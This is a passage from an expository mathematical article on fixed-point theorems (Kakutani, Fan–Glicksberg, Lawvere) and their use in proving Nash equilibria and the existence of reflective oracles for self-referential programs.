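Kakutani extends the theorem from simplices to any compact convex set C by enclosing C in a simplex and using a continuous map r that sends the simplex onto C and fixes every point of C, such as the map that sends each point to the nearest point of C. The correspondence x ↦ F(r(x)) satisfies the hypotheses on the simplex, so some x belongs to F(r(x)). Since F(r(x)) lies inside C, x is in C, so r(x) = x and x belongs to F(x). The deformation that extended Brouwer's theorem from simplices to other sets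 would be less convenient here because it can turn a convex value into a nonconvex one.

Nachbar instead approximates F with a continuous function whose graph stays inside a narrow tube around the graph of F. As the tube narrows, the fixed points of these functions approach a fixed point of F. If F(1/2) contains only 0 and 1, no such function exists, because a continuous function that goes from 1 to 0 must take the values in between, which puts its graph outside a narrow tube.

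### Nash's proof of 1950

Nash took about a page to define equilibrium and prove that it exists, and he credited the mathematician David Gale with suggesting the use of Kakutani's theorem to simplify the proof. For a combination σ of mixed strategies, let B(σ) be the set of combinations that counter it, meaning those in which each player's strategy is a best response to σ. The domain of B is compact and convex, as in the 1951 proof. Nash checks the remaining conditions in a few sentences, which Oyama (2024) expands in *Fixed Point Theorems*.

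*Non-empty values.* Each player has finitely many actions, so at least one action earns the most against the others' strategies. A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its actions earn, so it can't do better, and that action is a best response.

A player's set of best responses is convex because the player's expected payoff is linear in their own mixture. If two strategies both earn the maximum m, then mixing them with weights t and 1 − t earns tm + (1 − t)m = m, so the mixture is also a best response. The best responses are exactly the mixtures of the best actions. With three actions, they form a corner of the triangle of mixed strategies if one action is best, a side if two tie for best, and the whole triangle if all three tie.

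*Closed graph.* Suppose that σⁿ tends to σ, τⁿ tends to τ, and τⁿ counters σⁿ for every n. Write uᵢ(τᵢ, σ) for player i's expected payoff from τᵢ when everyone else keeps to σ. For any alternative strategy ρᵢ,

uᵢ(τᵢⁿ, σⁿ) ≥ uᵢ(ρᵢ, σⁿ).

Expected payoffs are continuous in the players' probabilities, so both sides of the inequality converge, and in the limit uᵢ(τᵢ, σ) ≥ uᵢ(ρᵢ, σ). This holds for every player i and every alternative strategy ρᵢ, so τ counters σ.

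By Kakutani's theorem, some σ belongs to B(σ). The fixed points of B are equilibria by definition, whereas proving that the fixed points of Nash's 1951 map are equilibria requires a separate argument. Each player's payoff needs to be linear only in that player's own mixture. It need not be linear in all the probabilities together, and in Matching Pennies it isn't, because the formula contains the product ab.

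Oyama also presents a proof from Nash's dissertation, which uses Brouwer's theorem and a limit. For each whole number k, an action's weight is 1/k minus the difference between the best action's payoff and its own, or zero if that is negative. Dividing the weights by their sum gives a mixed strategy that varies continuously with the other players' strategies and uses only actions with payoffs within 1/k of the best. By Brouwer's theorem, these approximate responses have a fixed point for every k, and any limit of such fixed points as k grows is an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies with k = 10, Even's approximate response is 0 up to b = 0.475, then rises steeply to 1 at b = 0.525 and stays there. As k grows, the rise narrows towards the vertical segment at b = 1/2.

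For two players, the best responses can be drawn on the square of pairs (a, b) as two sets, the pairs in which a is a best response to b and the pairs in which b is a best response to a. In Matching Pennies each set is a line with two right-angled bends, and the two lines meet only at (1/2, 1/2). Kakutani's paper includes a result, due to von Neumann, that gives conditions under which two such sets must meet. Let K and L be compact convex sets, and let U and V be closed sets of pairs (x, y) with x in K and y in L. Suppose that for every x the points y with (x, y) in U form a non-empty convex set, and that for every y the points x with (x, y) in V form a non-empty convex set. Then U and V have a pair in common. Von Neumann's proof used integrals. Kakutani gave a short proof by applying his own theorem to the correspondence that pairs the two responses, and he then derived a minimax theorem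 from the result. Nash's argument has the same structure, but it allows any number of players and doesn't require one side's gain to be the other's loss.

### Pure strategies and fixed rules for ties

Suppose that the players in Matching Pennies cannot mix. When b = 1/2, Even may show heads or tails, but cannot choose a = 1/2. The correspondence of pure best responses over the whole square still has a closed graph, but its values at ties are not convex, because they contain heads and tails without the mixtures between them. The correspondence has no fixed point, because a fixed point would have to be a corner of the square, and at every corner one player gains by switching.

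Suppose instead that the players always show heads when they are indifferent. Each response is now a single point and therefore convex, but the graph is not closed. Even responds with tails to b = 0.49, 0.499 and so on, but with heads to the limit, 1/2. All the responses are again corners, so this map has no fixed point either.

Tossing a fair coin at ties would give the map a fixed point at (1/2, 1/2) in this game. The map's graph would still not be closed, so Kakutani's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But the coin's bias has to match the equilibrium. If Even won 3 points from Odd instead of 1 when both pennies show heads, heads and tails would earn Even the same when 3b − (1 − b) = (1 − b) − b, which gives b = 1/3. Odd would be indifferent at a = 1/3. Both players would then show heads with probability 1/3 in the only equilibrium, and tossing a fair coin at ties would leave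 the map without a fixed point. One would have to know the equilibrium already to write down a rule that works. The set-valued best response allows every probability at a tie, and the fixed point then determines which ones the players use.

### Games with a continuum of actions

In many games the actions form a continuum, such as all the prices a shop might charge. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, studied games in which each player's payoff is concave in that player's own choice, meaning that a point between two choices earns at least the corresponding weighted average of their payoffs. If two choices are best responses, every choice between them is too. Each set of best responses is therefore convex, and Kakutani's theorem can give an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Rosen also let each player's constraints depend on what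 the others choose, as when two factories share a limit on their total pollution. He gave a stronger concavity condition under which the equilibrium is unique.

Without concavity, an equilibrium may again require mixing. Suppose a seeker picks a point x between 0 and 1 and a hider picks a point y. The hider's payoff is (x − y)², and the seeker's is −(x − y)². The seeker's best response is to copy y, and the hider's is to pick whichever of 0 and 1 is farther from x. If x = 1/2, both 0 and 1 are best responses for the hider, but no point between them is. The seeker's response followed by the hider's is the correspondence in the middle row of the table, which has no fixed point, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

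In a mixed equilibrium, the hider tosses a fair coin to choose between the two ends and the seeker picks 1/2. The seeker's expected loss against the coin toss is (x² + (1 − x)²)/2, which is smallest at x = 1/2. Against x = 1/2, the hider wins 1/4 at either end and less anywhere else. We can find this equilibrium by inspection, but proving that every game of this kind has one requires a fixed-point theorem for probability distributions over a continuum, and finitely many numbers are not enough to describe such distributions.

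### Compactness and the product topology

The averages of x, x², x³ and so on determine a probability distribution on the segment from 0 to 1. Each mixed strategy therefore corresponds to a different point with infinitely many coordinates, all between 0 and 1.

In infinitely many dimensions, a closed and bounded set need not be compact. In the space of infinite lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum, the distance between two lists is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The closed ball of radius 1 contains the points e₁ = (1, 0, 0, …), e₂ = (0, 1, 0, …) and so on. Any two of them are √2 apart, so no subsequence converges.

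Brouwer's theorem fails on this ball too. Write |x| for the distance of x from the origin, and consider the map

(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (√(1 − |x|²), x₁, x₂, …).

It is continuous, and it maps the ball to itself because the squares of the output's coordinates add up to 1. At a fixed point, each coordinate would equal the one before it, so all of them would be equal. Their squares have a finite sum, so they would all have to be zero. But then the first coordinate of the output would be 1, not 0, so the map has no fixed point.

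We can avoid this problem by changing what counts as convergence. In the product topology, a sequence of points converges if each coordinate converges, at whatever rate. The points eₙ now converge to the origin, because each coordinate is eventually 0. Being near a point in this topology means being near it in some finite number of coordinates, with no restriction on the rest.

With this notion of convergence, the set of all infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1 is compact. Any sequence of such lists has a subsequence along which the first coordinate converges, which has a further subsequence along which the second coordinate also converges, and so on. The diagonal sequence, formed from the first list of the first subsequence, the second list of the second, and so on, converges in every coordinate. Tychonoff's theorem gives compactness for products of any number of compact sets.

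However, fewer functions are continuous. On this set of lists, the sum x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + … is continuous, because the terms after the first few add up to very little. The least upper bound of the coordinates is not continuous, since it equals 1 at every eₙ and 0 at their limit. The map without a fixed point also stops being continuous. It sends eₙ to eₙ₊₁, so the images of the eₙ tend to the origin, but it sends the origin to e₁.

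### The theorem of Fan and Glicksberg

Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg both published extensions of Kakutani's theorem to infinite dimensions in 1952. In Delatte's (2022) version, the correspondence must still have non-empty convex values and a closed graph, but its domain is a non-empty compact convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff topological vector space. In such a space, addition and scaling are continuous, limits are unique, and every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex neighbourhood. One example is the space of all infinite lists of real numbers, with the product topology. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) states the theorem with the further conclusion that the set of fixed points is compact.

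*A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) reduces the problem to finitely many dimensions. Let S be the domain and F the correspondence, and let V be a closed convex neighbourhood of the origin that is symmetric, meaning that it contains −v whenever it contains v. Because S is compact, it contains finitely many points such that every point of S differs from one of them by an element of V. The weighted averages of these points form a finite-dimensional compact convex subset of S. For each x in this subset, the proof enlarges F(x) by adding every element of V to every point of F(x), then keeps the part that lies in the subset.

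This part is non-empty because each point of F(x) is within V of one of the chosen points. It is convex because F(x), V and the smaller set are all convex, and local convexity is what allows V to be chosen convex. The new correspondence also has a closed graph, so it has a fixed point by Kakutani's theorem. This point differs from some point of its image under F by an element of V. As V shrinks, these approximate fixed points accumulate at a point of S, which is a fixed point of F because F has a closed graph.

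In *A short proof of Fan's fixed point theorem*, Terkelsen (1974) proves the theorem directly from Brouwer's theorem using a partition of unity, a family of continuous nonnegative weights that add up to 1 at every point. Each weight can be made zero outside a small region. These weights can combine chosen values of a correspondence into a continuous function, much as linear interpolation does in Kakutani's proof.

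Glicksberg applied the theorem to games in which each player's set of actions is compact and the payoffs are continuous. A sequence of mixed strategies converges if the average of every continuous function of the action converges. When actions lie on the segment from 0 to 1, it is enough that the averages of x, x², x³ and so on converge, so this is again the product topology. For example, the strategy of always choosing 1/n converges to the strategy of always choosing 0 as n grows. The mixed strategies form a compact convex set.

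The rest follows Nash's proof. A player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own distribution, so the best responses form a convex set. This set is non-empty because a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum. The best-response map has a closed graph if expected payoffs are continuous in all the distributions together. With two players choosing points x and y on segments, some polynomial in x and y approximates the payoff function as closely as we like. When the players randomise independently, the expected value of a polynomial is a finite sum of products of averages of powers of x and powers of y, so it varies continuously with those averages. The expected payoff is therefore continuous, and the Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

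The actions have to form a compact set. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and whoever names the larger one wins a prize, with no prize for a tie. Against any mixed strategy, a player can win with probability as close to 1 as desired by naming a large enough number. An equilibrium would therefore require both players to win with probability 1, which is impossible. Glicksberg's argument also doesn't cover payoffs that jump, as in an auction where a slightly higher bid wins everything, because the graph of best responses may then not be closed.

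## Why a self-referential oracle must be a fixed point

When programs consult an oracle about their own behaviour, its answers affect what they return, and what they return determines which answers are correct. A correct oracle must therefore give answers that are still correct when the programs use them, which makes it a fixed point, like a Nash equilibrium.

### The liar machine

Suppose that an oracle D never randomises and, given any program that returns 0 or 1, answers with the program's output. A program can ask D what the program itself will return and then return the opposite, because Kleene's recursion theorem allows it to refer to its own code. If D answers 1, the program returns 0, and if D answers 0, it returns 1, so D is wrong either way. This program is called the liar machine, after the sentence "This sentence is false". The argument does not depend on how D works, so more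 computing power would not help.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) came to the problem through Solomonoff induction in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that might be producing a sequence of bits and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs run forever. The liar machine always halts, so it remains a problem even for an oracle that may answer either 0 or 1 when a program never halts and has to give the program's output only when there is one.

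Without an oracle, a program that tries to predict itself by running its own code, and then return the opposite, runs forever, just as two programs that simulate each other do. This avoids the contradiction, since the program never returns an output and a universal machine can simulate it faithfully. An oracle that always answers can't avoid the contradiction this way.

An oracle for the ordinary halting problem doesn't help, because it covers only programs that don't consult it. A second oracle could cover programs that use the first, a third could cover programs that use the second, and so on. But at every level the predictor is more powerful than the programs it predicts, so two players cannot predict each other this way, because each would have to be on a higher level than the other.

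### The definition

Fallenstein and colleagues put the oracle and the programs on the same level by asking about probabilities and letting the oracle randomise. Their machines can toss coins with any rational probability of heads and can consult an oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where p is a rational number from 0 to 1 and M is a machine that, when it runs with O, almost surely halts and returns 0 or 1. Let v be the probability that M returns 1, and let x be the probability that O answers 1 to the query. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

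- x = 1 whenever v > p,
- x = 0 whenever v < p,
- x can be any number from 0 to 1 when v = p.

An answer of 1 means that v is at least p, and an answer of 0 means that v is at most p. When v = p, both statements are true, so a reflective oracle never gives a false answer, even when it answers at random.

Each call uses fresh randomness, even if a machine repeats a query, so one number x for each query completely describes the oracle. Independent calls also prevent one program from discovering another's random choices. Suppose Even chooses a side of the penny by making a single query. If repeating a query always gave the same answer, Odd could make Even's query, show the other side, and win every time.

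The definition uses thresholds because no oracle could always report v exactly. A machine could return 1 if its own reported v is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise, which would make the report wrong.

### Two machines solved

Let M be a liar machine that makes the query (M, p) and returns the opposite of the answer, so that v = 1 − x. If v were above p, the oracle would have to answer 1, so M would always return 0 and v would be 0, which is not above p. If v were below p, the oracle would have to answer 0, so v would be 1, which is not below p. So v = p, which gives x = 1 − p.

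At p = 0.3, for example, the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7 and M returns 1 with probability 0.3. M tosses no coins, so all the randomness in its output comes from the oracle. At p = 1/2 both probabilities are 1/2, which is the solution that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives for the liar. An oracle that always gave the same answer at ties would fail here, because M would always return 0 or always return 1.

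Now let M return whatever O answers to (M, 1/2), so that v = x. If x = 1, then M always returns 1, and the answer 1 is correct. If x = 0, then M always returns 0, and the answer 0 is correct. If x = 1/2, then v equals the threshold and the definition allows any x, including 1/2. Any other value of x leads to a contradiction. At x = 0.7, for instance, v would be 0.7, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which would make x equal 1. The only solutions for this self-confirming machine are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1.

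We can draw both machines as correspondences. Take a value of x, work out v, and find the set of answers that the definition then allows. For the liar with threshold 1/2, this gives the correspondence from Matching Pennies that steps down from 1 to 0 at 1/2. For the self-confirming machine the step goes up instead of down, and it meets the diagonal three times. Here are four machines that ask about themselves with threshold 1/2:

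| What M returns | v | Solutions for x |
|---|---|---|
| the opposite of the answer | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| the answer | x | 0, 1/2 and 1 |
| the result of a fair coin toss, ignoring the answer | 1/2 | every number from 0 to 1 |
| 1 if two calls both give 0, and otherwise 0 | (1 − x)² | 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293 |

In the last row, the two calls are independent, so their probabilities multiply. The solution is irrational even though the machine uses only the threshold 1/2.

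The definition does not specify which solution to use in the second and third rows, so there are many reflective oracles. Programs that use the same oracle use the same solutions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) describes a reflective oracle as a way to select one fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other and make it known to all of them.

### Machines that may run forever

The definition extends to machines that may not halt. The oracle must answer 1 if the probability that M returns 1 is above p, and 0 if the probability that M returns 0 is above 1 − p. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must then answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but it can give either answer for thresholds in between.

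*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) also requires the oracle's answers to be consistent. For each machine and input, there must be a single number q such that the oracle answers 1 for every threshold below q and 0 for every threshold above it. In this example, q lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so the oracle in effect divides the missing probability of 0.2 between the two outputs. If M halts almost surely and returns 0 or 1, no probability is missing, and q = v.

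These answers let us replace M with a machine that almost surely halts. In the construction by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, the new machine queries the oracle about M with threshold 1/2 and tosses a fair coin. On heads it returns the oracle's answer. On tails it moves the threshold to 3/4 if the answer was 1 and to 1/4 if the answer was 0, then repeats the procedure, halving the move each time.

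The successive answers are the binary digits of q. The new machine returns the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so it returns 1 with probability exactly q. A random answer at a tie doesn't change this probability. If q = 1/4, for example, the answers are either 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, … or 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …, and both are binary expansions of 1/4.

### Recursion and order-preserving maps

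We can't avoid using a fixed-point theorem by defining a reflective oracle one query at a time, starting with the easy ones, because this procedure never reaches the liar machine. It starts with machines that never query the oracle, since their code alone determines v. Once the oracle has answers for these, we can work out v for machines that query it only about them, then for machines that query it only about those, and so on. But to answer the query about the liar, we would first need the answer to that same query.

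Recursion can also fail when no query repeats. Suppose that for every whole number n, machine Mₙ asks about Mₙ₊₁ with threshold 1/2 and returns the opposite of the answer. The recursion never reaches a machine that can be evaluated without another query. The answers 1, 0, 1, 0, … are consistent, as are 0, 1, 0, 1, … and a fair coin toss for every query. The machines' code does not determine which of these the oracle should give.

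The Knaster–Tarski theorem often handles circular definitions of this kind. It applies to a complete lattice, an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The segment from 0 to 1 is an example. A map is order-preserving if raising the input never lowers the output. By the theorem, every order-preserving map from a complete lattice to itself has a least and a greatest fixed point, even if the map is not continuous.

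Let f be the map, and let u be the least upper bound of all points x with x ≤ f(x). For each such x, x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u), so f(u) is also an upper bound, and therefore u ≤ f(u). Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)). Hence f(u) is one of the points x with x ≤ f(x), so f(u) ≤ u. The two inequalities give f(u) = u. On a segment, the graph of f must meet the diagonal because an order-preserving map can jump only upwards, and an upward jump cannot carry the graph from above the diagonal to below it.

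Oracles also form a complete lattice if we rank one below another whenever its x is no larger for any query. Suppose that a collection of machines always halt and ask only about one another, and that raising the oracle's probability of answering 1 never makes any of them less likely to return 1. We can update an oracle by making it answer 1 when v is at least p, and 0 otherwise. This update is order-preserving, so it has a fixed point, which never randomises and is a reflective oracle for these machines. For the self-confirming machine, the least fixed point has x = 0 and the greatest has x = 1.

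The liar machine reverses the order. Raising x from 0 to 1 lowers v from 1 to 0, so the updated answer also falls from 1 to 0. From either starting answer, repeated updates alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Programs in any general programming language can swap 0 and 1, so the theorem cannot give an oracle for all programs.

### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 F. William Lawvere published a theorem that captures what the liar argument and many similar arguments have in common. Imagine a table with one row and one column for each member of a set A, where each entry belongs to a set B of possible results. For example, if A is a set of programs, the entry in row a and column b is the result of running program a on the code of program b. Each row is a function from A to B. Lawvere proved that if every function from A to B appears as a row, then every function f from B to itself has a fixed point.

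Andrej Bauer's blog Mathematics and Computation (2019) gives a two-line proof. Applying f to each entry on the diagonal of the table produces a function from A to B, so this function appears as some row a. The entry in row a and column a is on the diagonal, and by construction it equals f applied to itself, so f leaves it unchanged.

The theorem also holds within a class of functions, such as the computable or the continuous ones, as long as the altered diagonal stays in the class. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* notes that many of the theorem's applications are negative. If some map on B has no fixed point, no table can contain every function. This is why no set can be matched with all of its subsets. Positive applications include the fixed-point combinators that make recursion possible in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language.

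When B is {0, 1}, the map that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point. If a deterministic oracle D could predict every program with access to D, we could use it to fill in a table of all such programs. Swapping the 0s and 1s on the table's diagonal would then give another program with access to D. That program would need its own row, which leads to the same contradiction as the liar machine. A third answer such as "unknown" doesn't help, because a program can return 1 when D answers 0 or "unknown" and return 0 when D answers 1, so none of the three answers is correct.

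If B is the segment from 0 to 1, the swap becomes the map x ↦ 1 − x, which fixes 1/2. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from the segment to itself has a fixed point. A discontinuous map may not have one, so the diagonal argument would apply again if a program's response to x could be discontinuous.

A program cannot do this, because it receives only random answers and never sees x itself. If it makes a limited number of calls, its probability of returning 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's probabilities and is therefore continuous. No limited number of calls can separate x = 0.5 from x = 0.5001 with certainty. The program could use the oracle to compare some probability with 1/2, but if that probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, which allows the values between the two sides of the jump.

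### The converse question

Lawvere's theorem neither rules out nor supplies a complete table with entries in [0, 1]. In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) asks whether such a table exists, and calls this the "converse Lawvere problem". A positive answer requires a topological space X (a set with a notion of which points are near each other) and a continuous map from X onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. Given such a map, Lawvere's theorem would prove Brouwer's theorem on a segment in two lines.

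Garrabrant was mainly interested in a model of agents that read each other's code. Each point of X is an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and its row gives the probability that it cooperates with each possible opponent. A small change in the opponent should change this probability only a little, and for every continuous way of responding to opponents, there should be an agent that responds that way.

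Garrabrant also asks for a stronger property that would let an agent's policy refer to the agent itself. An agent called FairBot could then cooperate with each opponent with the same probability that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. UnfairBot would cooperate with the probability that its opponent defects against it. A match between the two would be contradictory if they had to choose deterministically, but if they can randomize, both cooperate with probability 1/2.

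Simple candidates for X fail. If X is the segment from 0 to 1, it is compact, so its image under a continuous map is also compact. The space of continuous functions on the segment is not compact, since no subsequence of x, x², x³, … converges uniformly, so the map must miss some functions. If X is the whole number line, then for each n, the rows from −n to n share a bound on how abruptly they change near column n. Some continuous function exceeds this bound for every n, so it isn't equal to any row.

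The table also cannot list each function once, with the row varying continuously with the function. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat observed that the proof of Lawvere's theorem would then turn each continuous map f on the segment into one of its fixed points, in a way that varies continuously with f. This is impossible. For example, if f adds a small number t to every point of the segment and cuts the result off at 0 and 1, its only fixed point is 1 when t is positive and 0 when t is negative. As t passes through zero, f changes continuously but its fixed point jumps from one end of the segment to the other.

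Later in 2017 Eisenstat used reflective oracles to solve a version of the problem in which computability replaces topology. We number all the machines that can consult a reflective oracle O and use the binary search to replace each one with a machine that almost surely halts. We then make a table whose entry in row i and column n is the probability that the replacement for machine i returns 1 on input n. A machine with access to O can produce outputs with these probabilities.

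The table contains every function that such machines can compute, where computing a function means returning 1 with the right probability on each input. If machine i halts almost surely and returns 0 or 1, the replacement leaves its probabilities unchanged, so its function is row i. The machine that reverses the diagonal also has a row, and its diagonal entry is 1/2. Eisenstat used the recursion theorem to obtain the stronger property that FairBot needs. He also derived Brouwer's theorem from the table, but the derivation is circular because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses an extension of Kakutani's theorem.

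McCallum (2020) argues in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* that the answer is no for topological spaces whenever the space of functions has the standard topology for this purpose. Lawvere's proof is constructive but Brouwer's theorem is not, so McCallum looks for a restricted universe of numbers in which some continuous map from the segment to itself has no fixed point, and argues that the supposed table would produce a fixed point there.

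This step does not work as written, because every computable continuous map from the segment to itself has a computable fixed point. If some fraction is a fixed point, that point is computable. Otherwise, a program can compute whether the map moves each midpoint left or right, and can compute a fixed point by repeated halving. Counterexamples of the kind McCallum needs first appear on the square. The argument may be repairable, but the original question seems to be open for now.

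Brouwer's theorem does follow from Lawvere's in a less familiar setting. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) constructs a topos, a mathematical universe with its own internal logic, in which the whole numbers map onto the set of all infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. Each list is a function from the whole numbers to [0, 1], so this map gives the complete table that Lawvere's theorem needs. The law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice both fail in this universe.

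The construction starts from a self-referential sequence that Joseph Miller discovered. Its nth member is the number that the nth machine computes from the sequence itself, provided that the result is the same whichever approximations of the members the machine reads. A diagonal argument usually constructs a number that differs from every member by choosing, for each member, an interval to its left or right. When a member is close to the dividing line, two approximations of it can lead to opposite choices. The resulting number then depends on the approximations, so it does not count as computable from the sequence, and the diagonal argument fails.

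## The existence proof for reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues prove in an appendix that reflective oracles exist. A proof that imitated Nash's 1950 proof would start with any oracle, which is one number x for each query. Running each machine with this oracle gives the probability v that the machine returns 1, and the values of v determine which answers would be correct. This defines a map from oracles to sets of correct oracles, and a reflective oracle would be a fixed point of that map. The appendix uses a different map because a tiny change in x can make v jump.

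### Halting probabilities can jump

Let J be a machine that repeats a query until the answer is 1 and then returns 1. For every positive x, J almost surely halts, so v = 1. The average number of calls grows as x shrinks, and is 100 when x = 0.01. At x = 0, J runs forever, so v = 0.

This can't happen to a machine that almost surely halts with every oracle. For any small ε, such a machine halts within some number of steps T with probability at least 1 − ε. In T steps it can make only finitely many different queries, so a small enough change in the answers changes v by at most about 2ε. In an early version of the theory, which jessicata (2015) summarises in *Forum Digest*, the oracle answered 0 to every query about any machine without this halting property.

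No oracle could answer 0 whenever v is below p for every machine, including those that may run forever, so we can't impose this requirement to get better answers about machines like J. To see why, let C be a machine that repeats the query (C, 1/2) until the answer is 0 and then returns 1, and let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. If x < 1, C almost surely returns 1, so the oracle has to answer 1 every time, which contradicts x < 1. If x = 1, C almost surely runs forever and v = 0, so the oracle has to answer 0, which contradicts x = 1.

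The extended definition avoids the contradiction because it forces the answer 0 only when the machine returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. C never returns 0, so x = 1 is acceptable.

### Two sets of unknowns

Fallenstein and colleagues look for two functions at once. The first, query(M, p), is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p). The second, eval(M), assigns each machine M a number from 0 to 1. If M almost surely halts and returns 0 or 1, eval(M) will equal the probability that M returns 1. If M may run forever, eval(M) also includes some share of the probability that it does.

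In this proof, a "machine" includes the current contents of its tapes and its internal state, so one step of computation turns it into another machine with its own eval. Every machine has a finite description, so there are only countably many machines and pairs (M, p).

A choice of both functions is thus an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. With the product topology, the set of all such lists is a compact, convex subset of a locally convex space, as Fan's theorem requires.

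Because the lists are countable, we can also use sequences to check that the graph is closed, as *Multibit reflective oracles* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2015) does in an earlier version of the proof. Sequences are enough because we can define a distance that gives the product topology, halving the weight of each successive coordinate. With uncountably many coordinates, a set can contain the limit of every convergent sequence of its points without being closed.

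### The map

The correspondence f assigns to each pair (query, eval) the set of all pairs (query′, eval′) that satisfy two groups of rules. The first group compares eval with the threshold:

- query′(M, p) = 1 if eval(M) > p,
- query′(M, p) = 0 if eval(M) < p,
- query′(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1 if eval(M) = p.

The second group sets eval′(M) according to what M does in its next step:

| Next step of M | eval′(M) |
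|---|---|
| an ordinary computation step that leads to N | eval(N) |
| a coin toss that leads to N with probability c and otherwise to N′ | c · eval(N) + (1 − c) · eval(N′) |
| a call on (K, p) that leads to N if the answer is 1 and to N′ if it is 0 | y · eval(N) + (1 − y) · eval(N′), where y = query(K, p) |
| halting with output 1 | 1 |
| halting with output 0 | 0 |
| halting with any other output | any number from 0 to 1 |

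These rules involve only one step of M, so eval′(M) depends on at most three numbers in the old pair. Computing v would require following M for as long as it runs, and that dependence on the whole run caused the jump.

The liar machine queries the oracle about itself with threshold 1/2. Let x be the probability of the answer 1 and e the machine's eval, ignoring the steps in which the machine writes out its own code. Once the states that return 0 and 1 have their correct values, the call rule gives e′ = 1 − x. The threshold rule gives x′ = 1 if e is above 1/2 and x′ = 0 if it is below. Applying these rules repeatedly from (x, e) = (1, 0) gives (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and then (1, 0) again, the same cycle that best responses follow in Matching Pennies. The fixed point is again (1/2, 1/2).

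### Checking the conditions

Fan's theorem requires the set f(query, eval) to be non-empty and convex. Given the old pair, the rules treat each coordinate of the new pair separately, either fixing its value or allowing any value from 0 to 1. The set is therefore a product of single points and copies of the interval [0, 1], so it is non-empty, convex and closed.

To show that the graph is closed, suppose that (queryₙ, evalₙ) converges to (query, eval), that (query′ₙ, eval′ₙ) converges to (query′, eval′), and that each (query′ₙ, eval′ₙ) satisfies the rules for (queryₙ, evalₙ). We have to show that (query′, eval′) satisfies the rules for (query, eval). Each coordinate converges, and the rules for eval′ are equations that involve only sums and products of a few coordinates, so they still hold in the limit.

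The threshold rules also hold in the limit. If eval(M) > p in the limit, then evalₙ(M) > p from some n onwards, so query′ₙ(M, p) = 1 for those n and the limit is also 1. The case eval(M) < p is the same with 0 in place of 1. If eval(M) = p, every value is acceptable. The proof would fail here if the rule fixed an answer at equality. If the rule required 1, for example, evalₙ(M) could approach p from below, with an answer of 0 at every stage and in the limit.

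The function f is discontinuous only because of the threshold rules. If the oracle's probability of answering 1 instead rose steadily from 0 to 1 as eval(M) went from p − ε to p + ε, and the choice for invalid outputs were fixed, f would be continuous. An infinite-dimensional version of Brouwer's theorem would then give a fixed point. The resulting oracle could give wrong answers when eval(M) is within ε of p, just as the approximate responses in Nash's dissertation give only an approximate equilibrium.

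All the conditions of Fan's theorem hold, so some pair (query, eval) belongs to f(query, eval). The proof gives no procedure for finding it.

### From the fixed point to an oracle

Let O be the oracle that answers 1 to (M, p) with probability query(M, p). At the fixed point, the threshold rules make O's answers correct with respect to eval. We still have to relate eval to what the machines do when they run with O.

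For every machine M and every number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M returns 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M returns 0 within T steps. For T = 0 these bounds are 0 and 1, and eval(M) lies between them. Suppose the bounds hold for T and every machine, and that M's first step is an oracle call that leads to N with probability y and to N′ otherwise. The probability that M returns 1 within T + 1 steps is y times the probability that N returns 1 within T steps, plus 1 − y times the same probability for N′. By assumption these probabilities are at most eval(N) and eval(N′), so the total is at most y · eval(N) + (1 − y) · eval(N′), which equals eval(M) at the fixed point. The same argument works for the upper bound and for the other kinds of step.

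This argument relies on O using fresh randomness for every call. If O had to repeat its earlier answers, the behaviour of N could depend on calls that M made before, and the weighted average would no longer be right.

As T grows, the two bounds converge to

P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ P(M ≠ 0),

where P(M ≠ 0) includes the probability that M runs forever. If P(M = 1) is above p, then eval(M) is too, so O answers 1. If P(M = 0) is above 1 − p, then eval(M) is below p, so O answers 0. These are the conditions of the extended definition. When M almost surely returns 0 or 1, both bounds equal v, so eval(M) = v and the original definition holds as well.

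We can now see how the proof handles J, the machine that repeats a query until the answer is 1. One step after the call, J either returns 1 or is back where it started, so

eval(J) = x + (1 − x) · eval(J), or equivalently x(1 − eval(J)) = 0.

If x is positive, eval(J) must be 1, the true probability. If x = 0, the equation holds for every value of eval(J) from 0 to 1. Plotted against x, the solutions form a horizontal line at height 1 and a vertical line at x = 0, which together form a closed set. The graph of v is not closed, because it approaches the point (0, 1) but contains (0, 0) instead. The vertical line adds the missing point, as it does in the graph of best responses.

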